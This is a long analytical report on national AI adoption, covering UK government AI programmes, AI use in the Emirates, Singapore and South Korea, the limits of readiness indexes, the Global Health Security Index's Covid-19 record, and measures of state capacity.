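| Report on digital and AI progress in annual accounts | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Put digital and purchasing experts in senior posts | June 2026 | December 2026 |

DSIT blamed the delays on the reorganisation of the bodies involved and the time it took to find staff. Delays of six to ten months are common in government, and officials may have met some of the new dates. British governments accept most of this committee's recommendations, so the agreement was as weak a sign of future action as a published strategy, and the dates were more informative.

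Responsibility for AI has also moved between departments. Until 2024 the Cabinet Office led on AI in government while DSIT led on wider AI policy. The new government then united the teams in DSIT, partly to fix the confusion the NAO had found. By October 2026 the government had abolished DSIT. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee said this had deepened doubts about who was in charge. The government told the same committee that its financial systems could not produce an annual figure for digital spending, and promised an action plan on old systems by the end of the year.

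### Copilot and chest X-rays: two routes out of the pilot stage

The government's largest trial was of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text inside office software. From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations used it. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

The trial had no comparison group, and smaller studies were less favourable. The Department for Work and Pensions compared staff who had Copilot with staff who did not and estimated that it saved 19 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences, collected diaries and watched some users at work. Copilot users made slides faster but less well, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised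 productivity.

Microsoft's list price at launch was $30 per user per month, which would put the three-month trial at about $1.8 million before discounts. As a rough test, if a licence costs £20 a month and an hour of staff time costs £25, the licence costs as much as 9.6 hours of work a year, or 2.6 minutes per working day. It would therefore pay for itself even if 90% of the claimed 26 minutes were never saved or were wasted. Training and security cost extra, and the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked the Cabinet Office about both in the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026). He also asked how officials would turn saved minutes into benefits for the public sector. That question is harder, because a caseworker who finishes a memo early shortens a queue only if a manager changes how the team works.

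Copilot moved quickly through the early steps because it avoided the obstacles in the audits. Departments already used Microsoft's office software, the government had negotiated a discount for the whole public sector, and the assistant could help with emails and documents without connecting to an old benefits database. By 2026 Gallagher named it as an example of the everyday software through which government uses AI. It stalled at the last step, which would have to produce the £45 billion a year that ministers hope to save through digital technology. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee list that figure under "hype".

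In June 2023 the government set aside £21 million for hospitals in England to buy software that marks possible disease on chest X-rays, and 66 hospital trusts took part. Researchers led by University College London found that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the trusts were still not using the software on patients. The researchers blamed old and varied hospital computers, busy staff and doubts among some doctors.

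Seven months later the government reported that AI had assisted with 2.4 million scans, a third of the health service's chest X-rays. The fund comes to about £9 per scan, not counting the hospitals' own costs. The money was reserved for this purpose and the hospitals bought in groups, which probably explains why the programme survived its delays when so many pilots went no further than a report. The count is evidence of wide deployment but does not measure how many cancers doctors found earlier.

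Copilot reached more people in two years, but the X-ray programme got further in bringing AI into a service that the public depends on. A forecaster who looked only at the quality of the software would have had little reason to expect either result.

### Slow adoption and reasonable caution

Some delay is sensible when a mistake can deprive someone of money, liberty or health. The Post Office's Horizon accounting system was not AI, but its errors helped to convict hundreds of innocent branch managers. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades after the pandemic closed exam halls. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had recommended, and the government abandoned it within a week. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns of similar harms from AI, including profiling of prisoners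 that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. It adds that people often do not know an AI system has affected them, which makes it hard to appeal.

A simple calculation shows when a department should wait before deploying an AI tool. Suppose a tool would handle a million benefit claims a year and save £5 on each, or £5 million. If it wrongly refuses an extra 0.5% of claimants compared with staff, 5,000 people lose, say, £2,000 each, which is £10 million. The department should wait until the extra error rate is below 0.25%, and arguably longer, since the people who lose are poor and the savings go to someone else. The same calculation for a tool that takes meeting minutes gives no reason to wait. Waiting also harms people whose claims or scans sit in a backlog.

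Caution explains only part of Britain's record, and most of the delay that the auditors describe did not make anyone safer. Office assistants did spread before automated decisions, as caution would predict, but old databases and unfilled jobs held back harmless and dangerous uses alike. Safeguards were also late. The public register of algorithms had only 33 entries, far fewer than a cautious government would have had, and the government did not know which of its systems were most likely to fail. Some officials surely turned down risky projects for good reasons, but the NAO's survey could not distinguish those decisions from cases where departments were simply unable to deploy AI.

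The X-ray programme dealt with cancer, yet it reached a third of scans, which also weakens the idea that high stakes and wide use conflict. Medical regulators already had rules for approving such software, and a doctor still reads the image and makes the diagnosis. Benefit offices and prisons have no equally settled system for testing a tool before use and catching its errors afterwards, so AI that makes decisions about citizens will probably arrive there later, even if the software is just as good.

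## The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and South Korea: wide use in smaller states

Most working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI. Both states are much smaller than Britain but far ahead of it in Microsoft's table of AI use, where Britain ranks eighth. South Korea was behind the United States in early 2025 and now ranks 12th.

| Period | Emirates | Singapore | South Korea |
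|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 30.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 70.1% | 63.4% | 37.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 73.3% | 64.3% | 40.6% |

News reports disagree about the latest Emirati figure for AI use. IT之家 gives 70.1%, the same as for the first quarter, while อินโฟเควสท์ and the Emirati newspaper البيان, in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), give 73.3%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the Emirates extended its lead over Singapore. At 73.3% the lead grew from 6.7 to 9.0 points, whereas at 70.1% it would have shrunk to 5.8. South Korea gained 3.5 points in the latest quarter, the most of any country and just ahead of the Emirates' 3.2.

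### Why the Emirates and Singapore lead

Microsoft credits both countries' early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. High income and office-based work are other possible reasons. One way to test each explanation is to find a country that shares the trait but uses much less AI.

| Possible explanation | Country that shares the trait | Its AI user share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
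| High income | Qatar, richer per head than the Emirates | 43.5% (second quarter) |
| Office-based work | Switzerland, a financial centre like Singapore | 37.8% (first quarter) |
| Digital services already in place | Denmark, first in the United Nations' 2024 ranking of online government | 31.2% (first quarter) |
| Government as an early user | United States, whose federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024 | 33.0% (second quarter) |
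| Training programmes | Saudi Arabia, which launched a scheme in 2025 to train a million citizens in AI | 31.4% (second quarter) |

None of the five traits is enough by itself, though each could raise use when combined with others. Office work is a much better explanation for Singapore, whose economy depends largely on finance, trade and business services, than for the Emirates. Occupational exposure to AI is lower in the Emirates than in the United States because so many people in the Emirates work in construction, transport and private homes. Microsoft's correction for people who opt out of sharing data may make Denmark's figure too low.

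The argument that early government use of AI encourages residents to use it rests mostly on the Emirates. The country appointed a minister for AI in October 2017 and published a strategy for nine priority sectors the same year. Microsoft argues that, as a result, residents had met AI in public services for years before chatbots arrived. Canada also published a strategy in 2017 but spent the money on researchers, and 38.5% of its working-age people use AI. That contrast fits the idea that a strategy's content matters more than its date, although the two countries differ in many other ways. A government can also use AI heavily without changing what residents do, since people do not learn to use a chatbot by having software sort their visa applications.

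According to Microsoft, the Emirates aims to train one million people in AI by 2027, including 250,000 students and educators and 55,000 government employees. That is 11% of the country's roughly nine million people of working age. Even if every learner had already finished the course and would never have used AI without it, training would explain at most 11 points of the 30-point gap between the Emirates and Qatar. The real effect must be smaller, because the target date has not arrived and many students would have found ChatGPT anyway.

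Microsoft is not a neutral judge of these causes, because crediting training and far-sighted policy reflects well on both the company and its customer. It helps to run the training, and it forecasts that it and its partners will contribute $74.4 billion to the Emirati economy.

The Emirates and Singapore also have advantages that are not in the table. English is a common working language in both, and Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, cites earlier research that found higher use of generative AI in countries with high English proficiency. Both also have many migrant workers. But Qatar shares all of these traits. Dubai's larger role than Doha's as a regional business centre may explain some of the remaining gap, as may government promotion. With only two leading countries and at least seven candidate causes, nobody can say how much each contributes.

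### How far to trust the Emirati figure

Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the Emirates' population. Most migrants arrive as young adults, who use AI more than older people, and this makes the figure of 73.3% easier to believe. But many are labourers, cleaners and drivers, whose jobs give them little reason to use AI. If manual workers are 40% of the working-age population and use AI at half the rate of everyone else, 92% of everyone else would have to use it to reach 73.3% nationally.

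Microsoft's method can overstate AI use where there is this kind of inequality, because it uses the average number of PCs and tablets per working-age person. If half of a country's people have one computer at work and another at home, and the other half have none, the average is one each, the same as if everyone had one. If that average earns the top score on Microsoft's scale, and 70% of computer users visit AI sites, the formula puts AI use on computers at 70% of the population when the true share is 35%.

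Microsoft's assumption that phone and computer use are unrelated adds to the problem. If the two rates were equal, a combined share of 73.3% would come from 48.3% on each device:

1 − (1 − 0.483)² = 0.733

If the same people used AI on both devices, the Emirates' true share would be 48.3%. In this worst case, Singapore's share would fall from 64.3% to 40.3% and Norway's from 49.4% to 28.9%. The three countries would stay in the same order, and the Emirates' lead over Norway would narrow only from 24 points to 19.

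Qatar is the best evidence that the Emirates' lead isn't just an artefact of the device average. Qatar's workforce is at least as heavily foreign and as unequal, so that method should inflate its figure about as much, yet Qatar's figure is 30 points lower. The Emirates probably has the most widespread use among the countries Microsoft ranks, but its true share could easily be 10 or 20 points below the published one.

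The ranking also leaves out several of the small rich states that would make the best comparisons. Misra and colleagues made separate estimates only for countries with at least two million people and enough traffic, and grouped smaller ones into regions. Luxembourg, Iceland and Estonia fall below the population limit. Microsoft also compares Singapore, a single city, with countries that include rural areas. A figure for Paris or Oslo alone might be closer to Singapore's.

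Anthropic's records also show heavy use of Claude in Singapore, which supports the country's high rank in Microsoft's data. Use by firms is less impressive. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, reported that 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024, although that was more than three times the share a year earlier. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 66% of AI users in Singapore said they produced work they could not have done a year before, compared with 58% worldwide. Only 24% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, about the same as the world average of 26%. Workers in Singapore seem to have got further with AI than workers elsewhere without much more direction from their employers.

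### South Korea's rise

Microsoft attributes South Korea's rise in 2025 to national policy, models that work much better in Korean, and a craze for AI-generated images. The dates of these developments help to separate their effects.

In September 2025 South Korea's government turned its AI coordinating body into a National AI Strategy Committee with members from several ministries. Later that year it announced more AI-focused science high schools outside the big cities. Microsoft also lists the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 but which took effect only in January 2026. Much of the growth came before these measures could have had any effect. According to Microsoft, the number of AI users in South Korea grew by just over 80% between October 2024 and late 2025, which implies that about 17% of working-age people used AI at the start. The share rose about nine points to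 25.9% in the first half of 2025, and another five points in the second half. Policy may have contributed more in 2026, when growth sped up again, but a new committee and future schools are unlikely to have led millions of adults to start using AI within months.

The image craze fits the dates better. In spring 2025 people around the world used ChatGPT's new image generator to turn photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. This took no technical skill, and people could share the results immediately. Microsoft reports that the craze brought in millions of first-time users in South Korea and that many went on to try other features. That matters most, because otherwise use would have spiked and then fallen.

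Models became much better at Korean. On questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, once the best free model, scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A model that scores 16 will often misunderstand a request to draft a letter to a landlord, so the user gives up. Once a model is reliable enough for everyday tasks, many people find it useful at about the same time, which could explain why use jumped instead of climbing steadily.

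Microsoft dates the turning point to April 2025, when it says OpenAI released GPT-4o to all users. But free users had had limited access to it since May 2024. The main novelty in spring 2025 was the image generator, so the surge that April is better evidence for the effect of the image craze than for that of improved language ability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a better test of the effect of language ability, although it was also better in English and at most other things.

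Japan had similar advantages but uses much less AI. On one general-knowledge test, GPT-4o scored 69% in Japanese and 75% in English, while GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English, so asking in Japanese was no longer a disadvantage. Japan is the home of Studio Ghibli, and its parliament passed an AI law in 2025. Its AI user share has grown quickly, from about 17% in the first half of 2025 to 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026, but it is still 16 points below South Korea's. The models' better language skills and the image craze may help explain why use rose in both countries when it did, but they don't explain why it rose so much further in South Korea.

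Microsoft extends the language explanation to Asia as a whole, because 12 of the 15 countries with the fastest growth since June 2025 are there. Its main evidence is a test that covers 14 languages besides English. These include Korean, Japanese and Spanish, the language of El Salvador, which is also among the 15, but not Thai, Turkish, Persian, Vietnamese, Russian or the main language of any other country in the group. Models have probably improved in those languages too, but the test cannot show by how much. Percentage growth also favours countries that started low. Thailand's user share was still only 12.4% after growing 36% by early 2026.

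### What an index could have recorded in advance

Readiness indexes already reflected South Korea's AI policies in 2024, and the Oxford Insights index ranked the country third that year. In the first half of 2025, it was still only 25th in AI use. Its use then grew far more than that of other countries the index had ranked just as highly, so the ranking doesn't explain the growth, even if South Korea had the capacity all along and lacked only a product worth using.

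| Country | Place on the 2024 Oxford index | Rise in AI user share, first half of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 6.7 points |
| Singapore | 2 | 5.7 points |
| South Korea | 3 | 14.7 points |
| France | 4 | 8.7 points |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 7.3 points |

The United States also combined a high score with low use. Its user share started within half a point of South Korea's but rose less than half as much.

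Researchers publish tests of how well the leading models work in different languages, so index compilers could have included a score for each country's main language. The usual indexes leave this out because they score what a country has or does, and an American company improved the models' Korean. A language score would have identified countries where AI use had room to grow, but forecasters would still have had to predict when a better model would arrive. A 2024 list based on such scores would have included both Japan and South Korea, and would have correctly indicated the direction of change in both.

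Nobody could have put the image craze in an index. At most, a compiler could have measured how readily a population takes up new consumer products, perhaps from how quickly earlier apps spread. South Korea would probably have scored well, but this measure too would be evidence of past adoption rather than an input.

### Countries that outperform their economic structure

The World Bank has looked for countries that do better than their economies would predict, but what it measures is readiness, not use. Mandon, an economist there, starts from the IMF's AI Preparedness Index and fits a line:

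preparedness = α + β × economic complexity + ε

Economic complexity measures how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. The term ε is a country's actual score minus the score the line predicts. A country counts as an overperformer if ε is positive and its score exceeds both the average and the median for its income group.

Twenty-four countries qualify, including Singapore and South Korea but not the Emirates, which has the widest use in the world. Use in the ten high-income overperformers covers most of the range found among rich countries. In early 2026, the user share was 63.4% in Singapore, 48.6% in Norway, 31.2% in Denmark and 22.5% in Japan.

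The list doesn't predict growth in use much better. It includes four of Microsoft's 15 fastest-growing countries (South Korea, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam). A random draw of 15 from the 147 economies that Microsoft covers would include two or three countries on the list on average, so four could be modest luck. The test is a little unfair to Mandon, who didn't set out to forecast use.

The World Bank blog post on the study, *AI readiness is a policy choice*, argues that regulation and ethics are the top driver of overperformance at every income level. But they make up one of the four pillars of the IMF's score, so a government that passes a privacy law raises its score directly, whether or not AI use increases. Rwanda, the only low-income country on the list, earned its place partly with a Responsible AI Office and a privacy law. These may well be good policies, and they may prevent harm,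 but the study does not show that they lead to more AI use.

Mandon's paper also includes evidence against the blog post's title. He tested 67 historical, political and economic indicators against the preparedness index, and life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the best predictors. Because conditions in 1960 predict the score well, it cannot be mainly the result of recent choices, although a country's gap from the line might be.

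### Use before readiness in poorer countries

Poorer countries often start using AI before they have the laws, skills or strategy that raise scores on readiness indexes. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), draws on 26 AI readiness assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026 at governments' request. It describes AI entering public systems through procurement, suppliers' platforms and programmes in particular sectors. For example, a ministry that renews its office software may receive an AI assistant in the next update, before it has rules on which records staff can paste into the assistant.

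Montenegro's government scored 2.4 out of 5 as a user of AI in a 2024 assessment summarised in Digital Watch's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)*. The country had no national AI strategy, and most of the AI use the assessors found was by individuals with tools such as ChatGPT.

UNDP concludes that once a country has started using AI, assessing its readiness is more useful for diagnosing problems than for measuring preparation. An assessor would ask which missing skill or rule is now causing trouble, and whether a ministry has become dependent on one supplier. That is a sensible use of the same information, but it doesn't forecast whether a country will start using AI. UNDP also warns that the 26 countries are not a representative sample. Governments that ask for an AI assessment are probably more interested in AI than most, so the study shows that use can precede readiness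 but not how often.

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that nearly 70% of the world's AI users are in developing countries, even though use is close to 5% in many low-income ones. Microsoft's second-quarter figures are consistent with this. AI use among working-age people was 28.8% in the richer countries Microsoft calls the Global North, 16.2% in the Global South and 18.8% worldwide. These rates imply that 79% of working-age people live in the South, which gives it 68% of all users.

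Jordan is far poorer than Japan and is not on Mandon's list of overperformers, but 27.0% of its working-age people used AI in late 2025, compared with about 19% in Japan. People with good internet access in poorer countries can use the same free chatbots as anyone else, without their governments preparing anything first.

Foreign companies can also quickly change how much a poor country uses AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot that needs no credit card, and Microsoft estimates that its use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Chinese companies, including Huawei, promoted it there through partnerships and telecoms services. DeepSeek also has a large market share in some countries where American services face restrictions, including 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. Its launch would not have immediately changed any of these countries' readiness scores.

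A low score is still useful if it reflects a lack of electricity, internet access or devices. A missing strategy or AI law is a much weaker reason to forecast low use by the public, but it may be a better reason to expect trouble in government, where officials are using tools that nobody has checked.

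## The Global Health Security Index: a readiness score tested by a pandemic

Covid-19 tested a national readiness index more directly than any event has yet tested an AI readiness index. On 24 October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index, which scores how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Less than five months later the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic.

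The Global Health Security Index scored countries before the pandemic, nearly every country then went through it, and a death is easier to define than "using AI". AI indexes have had no comparable test, because generative AI spread while their compilers were still changing what they scored. Even with this clearer test, researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether the health index had predicted anything.

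### How the index scored countries

Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered 140 questions about each country, using only public information. The index combines the answers into a weighted score out of 100, as AI readiness indexes do. Its six categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. The last covers conditions that make a country vulnerable, such as an ineffective government or low public confidence in it.

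The average score was just over 40 overall and 51.9 for the 60 richest countries, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, but the GHS Index's launch statement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), warned that no country was fully prepared.

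### Early studies with reported deaths

By 15 May 2020 the United Kingdom had reported 495 Covid-19 deaths per million people and the United States 260. New Zealand, 35th on the index, had reported four. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich OECD countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to that date. The United States came 32nd on these measures and the United Kingdom 35th. The rank correlation between the index and performance was −0.41, so countries that scored higher on the index tended to do worse in the pandemic.

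One of the four measures, the recovery rate, was nearly meaningless. It was 0.45% for the United Kingdom, almost certainly because the government did not publish recoveries, and 124% for New Zealand. Norway had only 43 deaths per million but ranked 26th, partly because its recovery rate was 0.39%.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues' *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of deaths in the first half of 2020, found a weak correlation of 0.31 between the index and reported deaths per million, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The WHO's own preparedness assessment did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. *Explaining covid-19 performance*, published in the BMJ in January 2021, listed ten possible reasons for the index's failure, including its neglect of political, economic and social conditions. Two years later,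 Markovic, Salom and colleagues' *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reported that most published studies had found that the index failed its first real test, the pandemic.

These results depended heavily on when deaths were counted, and the early studies partly measured which countries the virus had reached first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Their scores correlated with Covid-19 death rates at 0.52 early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. Slovakia was fifth in Abbey's ranking with five deaths per million, but its official toll had passed 2,000 per million by the middle of 2021.

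### Infections, fatality and trust in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the medical journal The Lancet. They covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and used estimates that corrected for unreported deaths. They also measured separately how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. A country with good hospitals might do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

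The study first adjusted for conditions that governments cannot quickly change. For infections, these included income, altitude, population density and season. For the fatality rate, they included age, which accounted for 47% of the variation between countries. The index and its components did not predict the remaining variation in either outcome, and neither did the WHO's assessment or measures of health-care capacity.

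Trust predicted infections better than the index did. Countries where more people trusted the government or one another had fewer infections, though not lower fatality rates. If the relationship was causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut global infections by 12.9%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40.3%.

Those percentages are uncertain because countries with low trust also tend to have more corruption and inequality, and any of the three could be the cause. Some of the trust surveys ran as late as 2021, so people may have been judging how their government had handled the pandemic.

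Bollyky and colleagues pointed out that these indexes were designed to find gaps, not to predict outcomes. An index that forecasts badly can still be useful for finding gaps, but readers should not use it as a forecast.

### Counting the missing deaths

The case for the index rests on better measurement of deaths. Reported Covid-19 deaths depend on testing and record-keeping, which also raise a country's score on the index, so well-prepared countries tend to report more of their deaths. Excess deaths, the difference between all deaths in a period and the number expected in normal conditions, avoid much of this problem.

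Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and also adjusted for age. Since few countries publish Covid-19 deaths by age, they borrowed the American pattern:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US Covid-19 death rate in an age group × people in that age group)

A ratio above 1 means that more people died than would have at American rates. In the invented example below, both countries have a million people, and the American rates are 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 14 per 1,000 people 65 and older.

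| | Older country, good records | Younger country, poor records |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 or over | 20% | 3% |
| Reported Covid-19 deaths | 2,700 | 400 |
| Excess deaths | 2,700 | 2,000 |
| Deaths expected at American rates | 3,600 | 1,390 |
| Mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.44 |

The older country did almost seven times worse on reported deaths and somewhat worse on excess deaths, but much better once age is included.

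The same thing happened in the real data. Before the age adjustment, the index's correlation with excess mortality was 0.11, close to zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. With income held constant, a score five points higher went with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The 2019 edition of the index gave nearly the same result as the 2021 edition, which matters because the compilers produced the 2021 scores after the pandemic had begun.

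A follow-up study also led by Ledesma, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), shows the reversal in steps. The figures below give the ratio of death rates for a score 10% higher, over the first 300 days after a country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
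| Deaths corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected deaths, adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

The estimate changed from a 3% increase in deaths to a 10% decrease, although the countries, the index and the virus were the same. But the last interval extends to 1.00, so the result does not quite rule out that the score made no difference.

The GHS Index reported that the 2023 result showed the vast majority of countries with strong capacities had lower mortality than less prepared ones. That overstates the result, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in mortality. Even with the better data, the United States, which ranked first on the index, had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio of 57 high-income countries.

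The categories help to explain why. The table sets the two leading countries' ranks in 2019 beside each category's correlation with the mortality ratio.

| Category | United States | United Kingdom | Correlation with mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1st | 10th | −0.32 |
| Detection and reporting | 1st | 6th | −0.25 |
| Rapid response | 2nd | 1st | −0.34 |
| Health system | 1st | 11th | −0.29 |
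| International norms | 1st | 2nd | −0.21 |
| Risk environment | 19th | 26th | −0.59 |

Both countries scored lowest in the category that correlated most strongly with deaths. Within that category, government effectiveness correlated with mortality at −0.60, compared with −0.23 for having a national emergency plan. The United States also scored 98.2 out of 100 for detection, but its own rules slowed the use of tests in early 2020, so laboratories that the index had counted were not used in time.

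### How far the reversal holds

The negative correlation depends on the source of the excess death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or The Economist, the correlation with the overall index disappeared, and only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

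In countries that score under 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Most of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups estimate deaths with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two groups rely too heavily on reported deaths, and cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many deaths as the official count. This is a reasonable argument for higher estimates, but it does not show that IHME's are right. If a model infers missing deaths from national conditions that the index also scores, some of the correlation comes from the model.

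The authors also had an interest in the answer, although they published the results that went against that interest. Three of the eight worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and two worked for the Gates Foundation, which had helped pay for the index.

Researchers also disagree about how to adjust for income. Ledesma and colleagues apparently used GDP per head without taking its logarithm, which treats an extra $1,000 as equally important in Niger and Norway. If it matters more in Niger, their analysis may attribute some of the effect of income to the index. Members of the Lancet team objected in a 2024 letter that such tests "must properly account for national income", and Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2024) published a reply.

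The Lancet method, by contrast, probably underestimates the effect of preparedness, because Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income and other conditions from the outcome but not from the preparedness scores. In a linear model, if those conditions account for half of the variation in the scores, the estimate is half what it should be.

Two newer studies narrow the disagreement. Boyd, Baker and Wilson's December 2025 analysis, which they summarise in *The Global Health Security Index*, used the 2019 scores, the logarithm of income and a measure of corruption. They separated islands from other countries because islands could close their borders more easily. Among non-islands, higher scores predicted lower mortality. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. Among the 47 islands, the score did not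 predict mortality, which averaged 59 per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. The United Kingdom, which ranked second in the index, counts as an island here. Boyd and colleagues' mortality data come from a project that IHME coordinates, so their study doesn't settle the dispute over death counts.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used complete monthly death records from 59 countries instead of modelled counts. Countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relationship was weaker within advanced and emerging economies taken separately, and was not significant in most years. They conclude that the index is mainly a marker of a country's general capacity.

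A narrower range of scores within each group explains little of that weakening, because scores varied almost as much within each group as in the whole sample (the standard deviation was about 9 points within groups and at most 11 overall). But a modest effect is hard to detect after splitting 59 countries into two small groups. The index probably did carry some information about deaths outside islands, though much less than the pooled correlation suggests, and much of that information reflected wealth and the quality of government.

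### Lessons for testing AI indexes

An analyst should settle how to measure AI use before judging whether an index predicts it. France is well ahead of the United States in Microsoft's figures but behind it in the seven-country survey of workers. An index that ranks the United States above France would therefore match the survey but not Microsoft's figures. The data on AI use, like those on Covid-19 deaths, may be least accurate in the countries that score lowest, since several West African states have only a regional average.

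Health researchers looked hard for errors because the first results were surprising. If well-prepared countries had reported fewer deaths in May 2020, far fewer people would have asked about age or missing records. Someone testing an AI index should therefore choose the usage data and the date in advance, and also publish the results for other measures. The date matters because an early lead can vanish, as Slovakia's did.

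Countries also differ in ways that affect AI use but have little to do with readiness. Age is one, since younger people use AI more. Suppose that in a reference country 60% of working-age people under 35 use AI and 30% of older ones do. At those rates, a country where 70% of working-age people are under 35 would have a user share of 51%, and one where 40% are would have 42%. If both have 45%, the younger country has 0.88 times its expected share and the older one has 1.07 times.

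Tests of an AI index also need to adjust for income, language and whether American AI services are available. The index may predict well in one group of countries and not at all in another, just as the health index performed differently for islands. An analyst can also adjust for too much. If a national programme raises AI use by putting computers in offices, a test that holds the number of computers constant will wrongly find that the programme had no effect.

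## State capacity and what separates the cases

Across countries, Covid-19 mortality was more closely linked to government effectiveness than to whether a country had a national emergency plan. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It is an obvious possible explanation for why countries with plenty of chips, researchers or published strategies use AI to such different degrees.

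### Defining and measuring state capacity

Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, limit the concept of state capacity to tasks that nearly every modern state takes on: defending its territory, keeping order, providing the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They leave out outcomes such as school enrolment, because a government may be able to do something and choose not to. Likewise, a ministry with few AI systems may be unable to run them or may have decided not to.

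The two political scientists distinguish the capacity to tax, the capacity to control territory and enforce the law, and the capacity to administer policy through competent officials. Nobody can observe any of these directly, so they use 21 indicators, including how often a country holds a census, how experts rate its bureaucracy, and what share of its taxes comes from income (tariffs are much easier to collect). They treat capacity as a hidden quantity behind all of them:

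indicator = c + λ × capacity + error

For each indicator, the model estimates the constants c and λ from all countries and years, where λ measures how strongly the indicator moves with capacity. The capacity scores are the ones that best fit all 21 equations together. A country with regular censuses, a high income-tax share and a well-rated bureaucracy gets a high score because high capacity would account for all three. The number of police officers per head is almost useless as an indicator, since its correlation with the final score is 0.03.

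Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate two or three separate kinds of capacity, but only the model with a single score worked consistently. States that tax well usually administer well too. But a single score can hide large differences within a state. The Soviet Union, for example, equipped its armed forces far better than its civilian factories.

They tested the scores on tasks that have little to do with how they built the scores. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the postal service would return them. About 60% came back, after an average of 228 days. With income per head held constant, a country one point higher on capacity (about one standard deviation) returned 20.8 percentage points more of the letters and returned them 69 days sooner. Such a country also scored 0.11 higher on the United Nations'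 e-government index, which runs from 0 to 1. That is the closest of their tests to deploying technology in government, although the index also measures telecoms and schooling.

Capacity in 1960 predicted conditions in 2010 as well. With starting income, democracy and tax revenue held constant, one extra point went with 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and five more years of life expectancy. Income per head was about 80% higher. (Hanson and Sigman give 59%, but their estimate of 0.59 is for the logarithm of income, and e^0.59 is 1.80.)

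The World Bank's government effectiveness score is more widely used than Hanson and Sigman's measure. It combines experts' ratings with surveys of firms and households about public services, the civil service and policymaking. The two measures correlate at 0.91, so in most countries the choice between them matters little. Critics object to the way the World Bank combines its sources and to the blurred boundaries between its governance scores. Experts may also rate a civil service highly partly because the country is rich, in which case the score will predict whatever wealth predicts.

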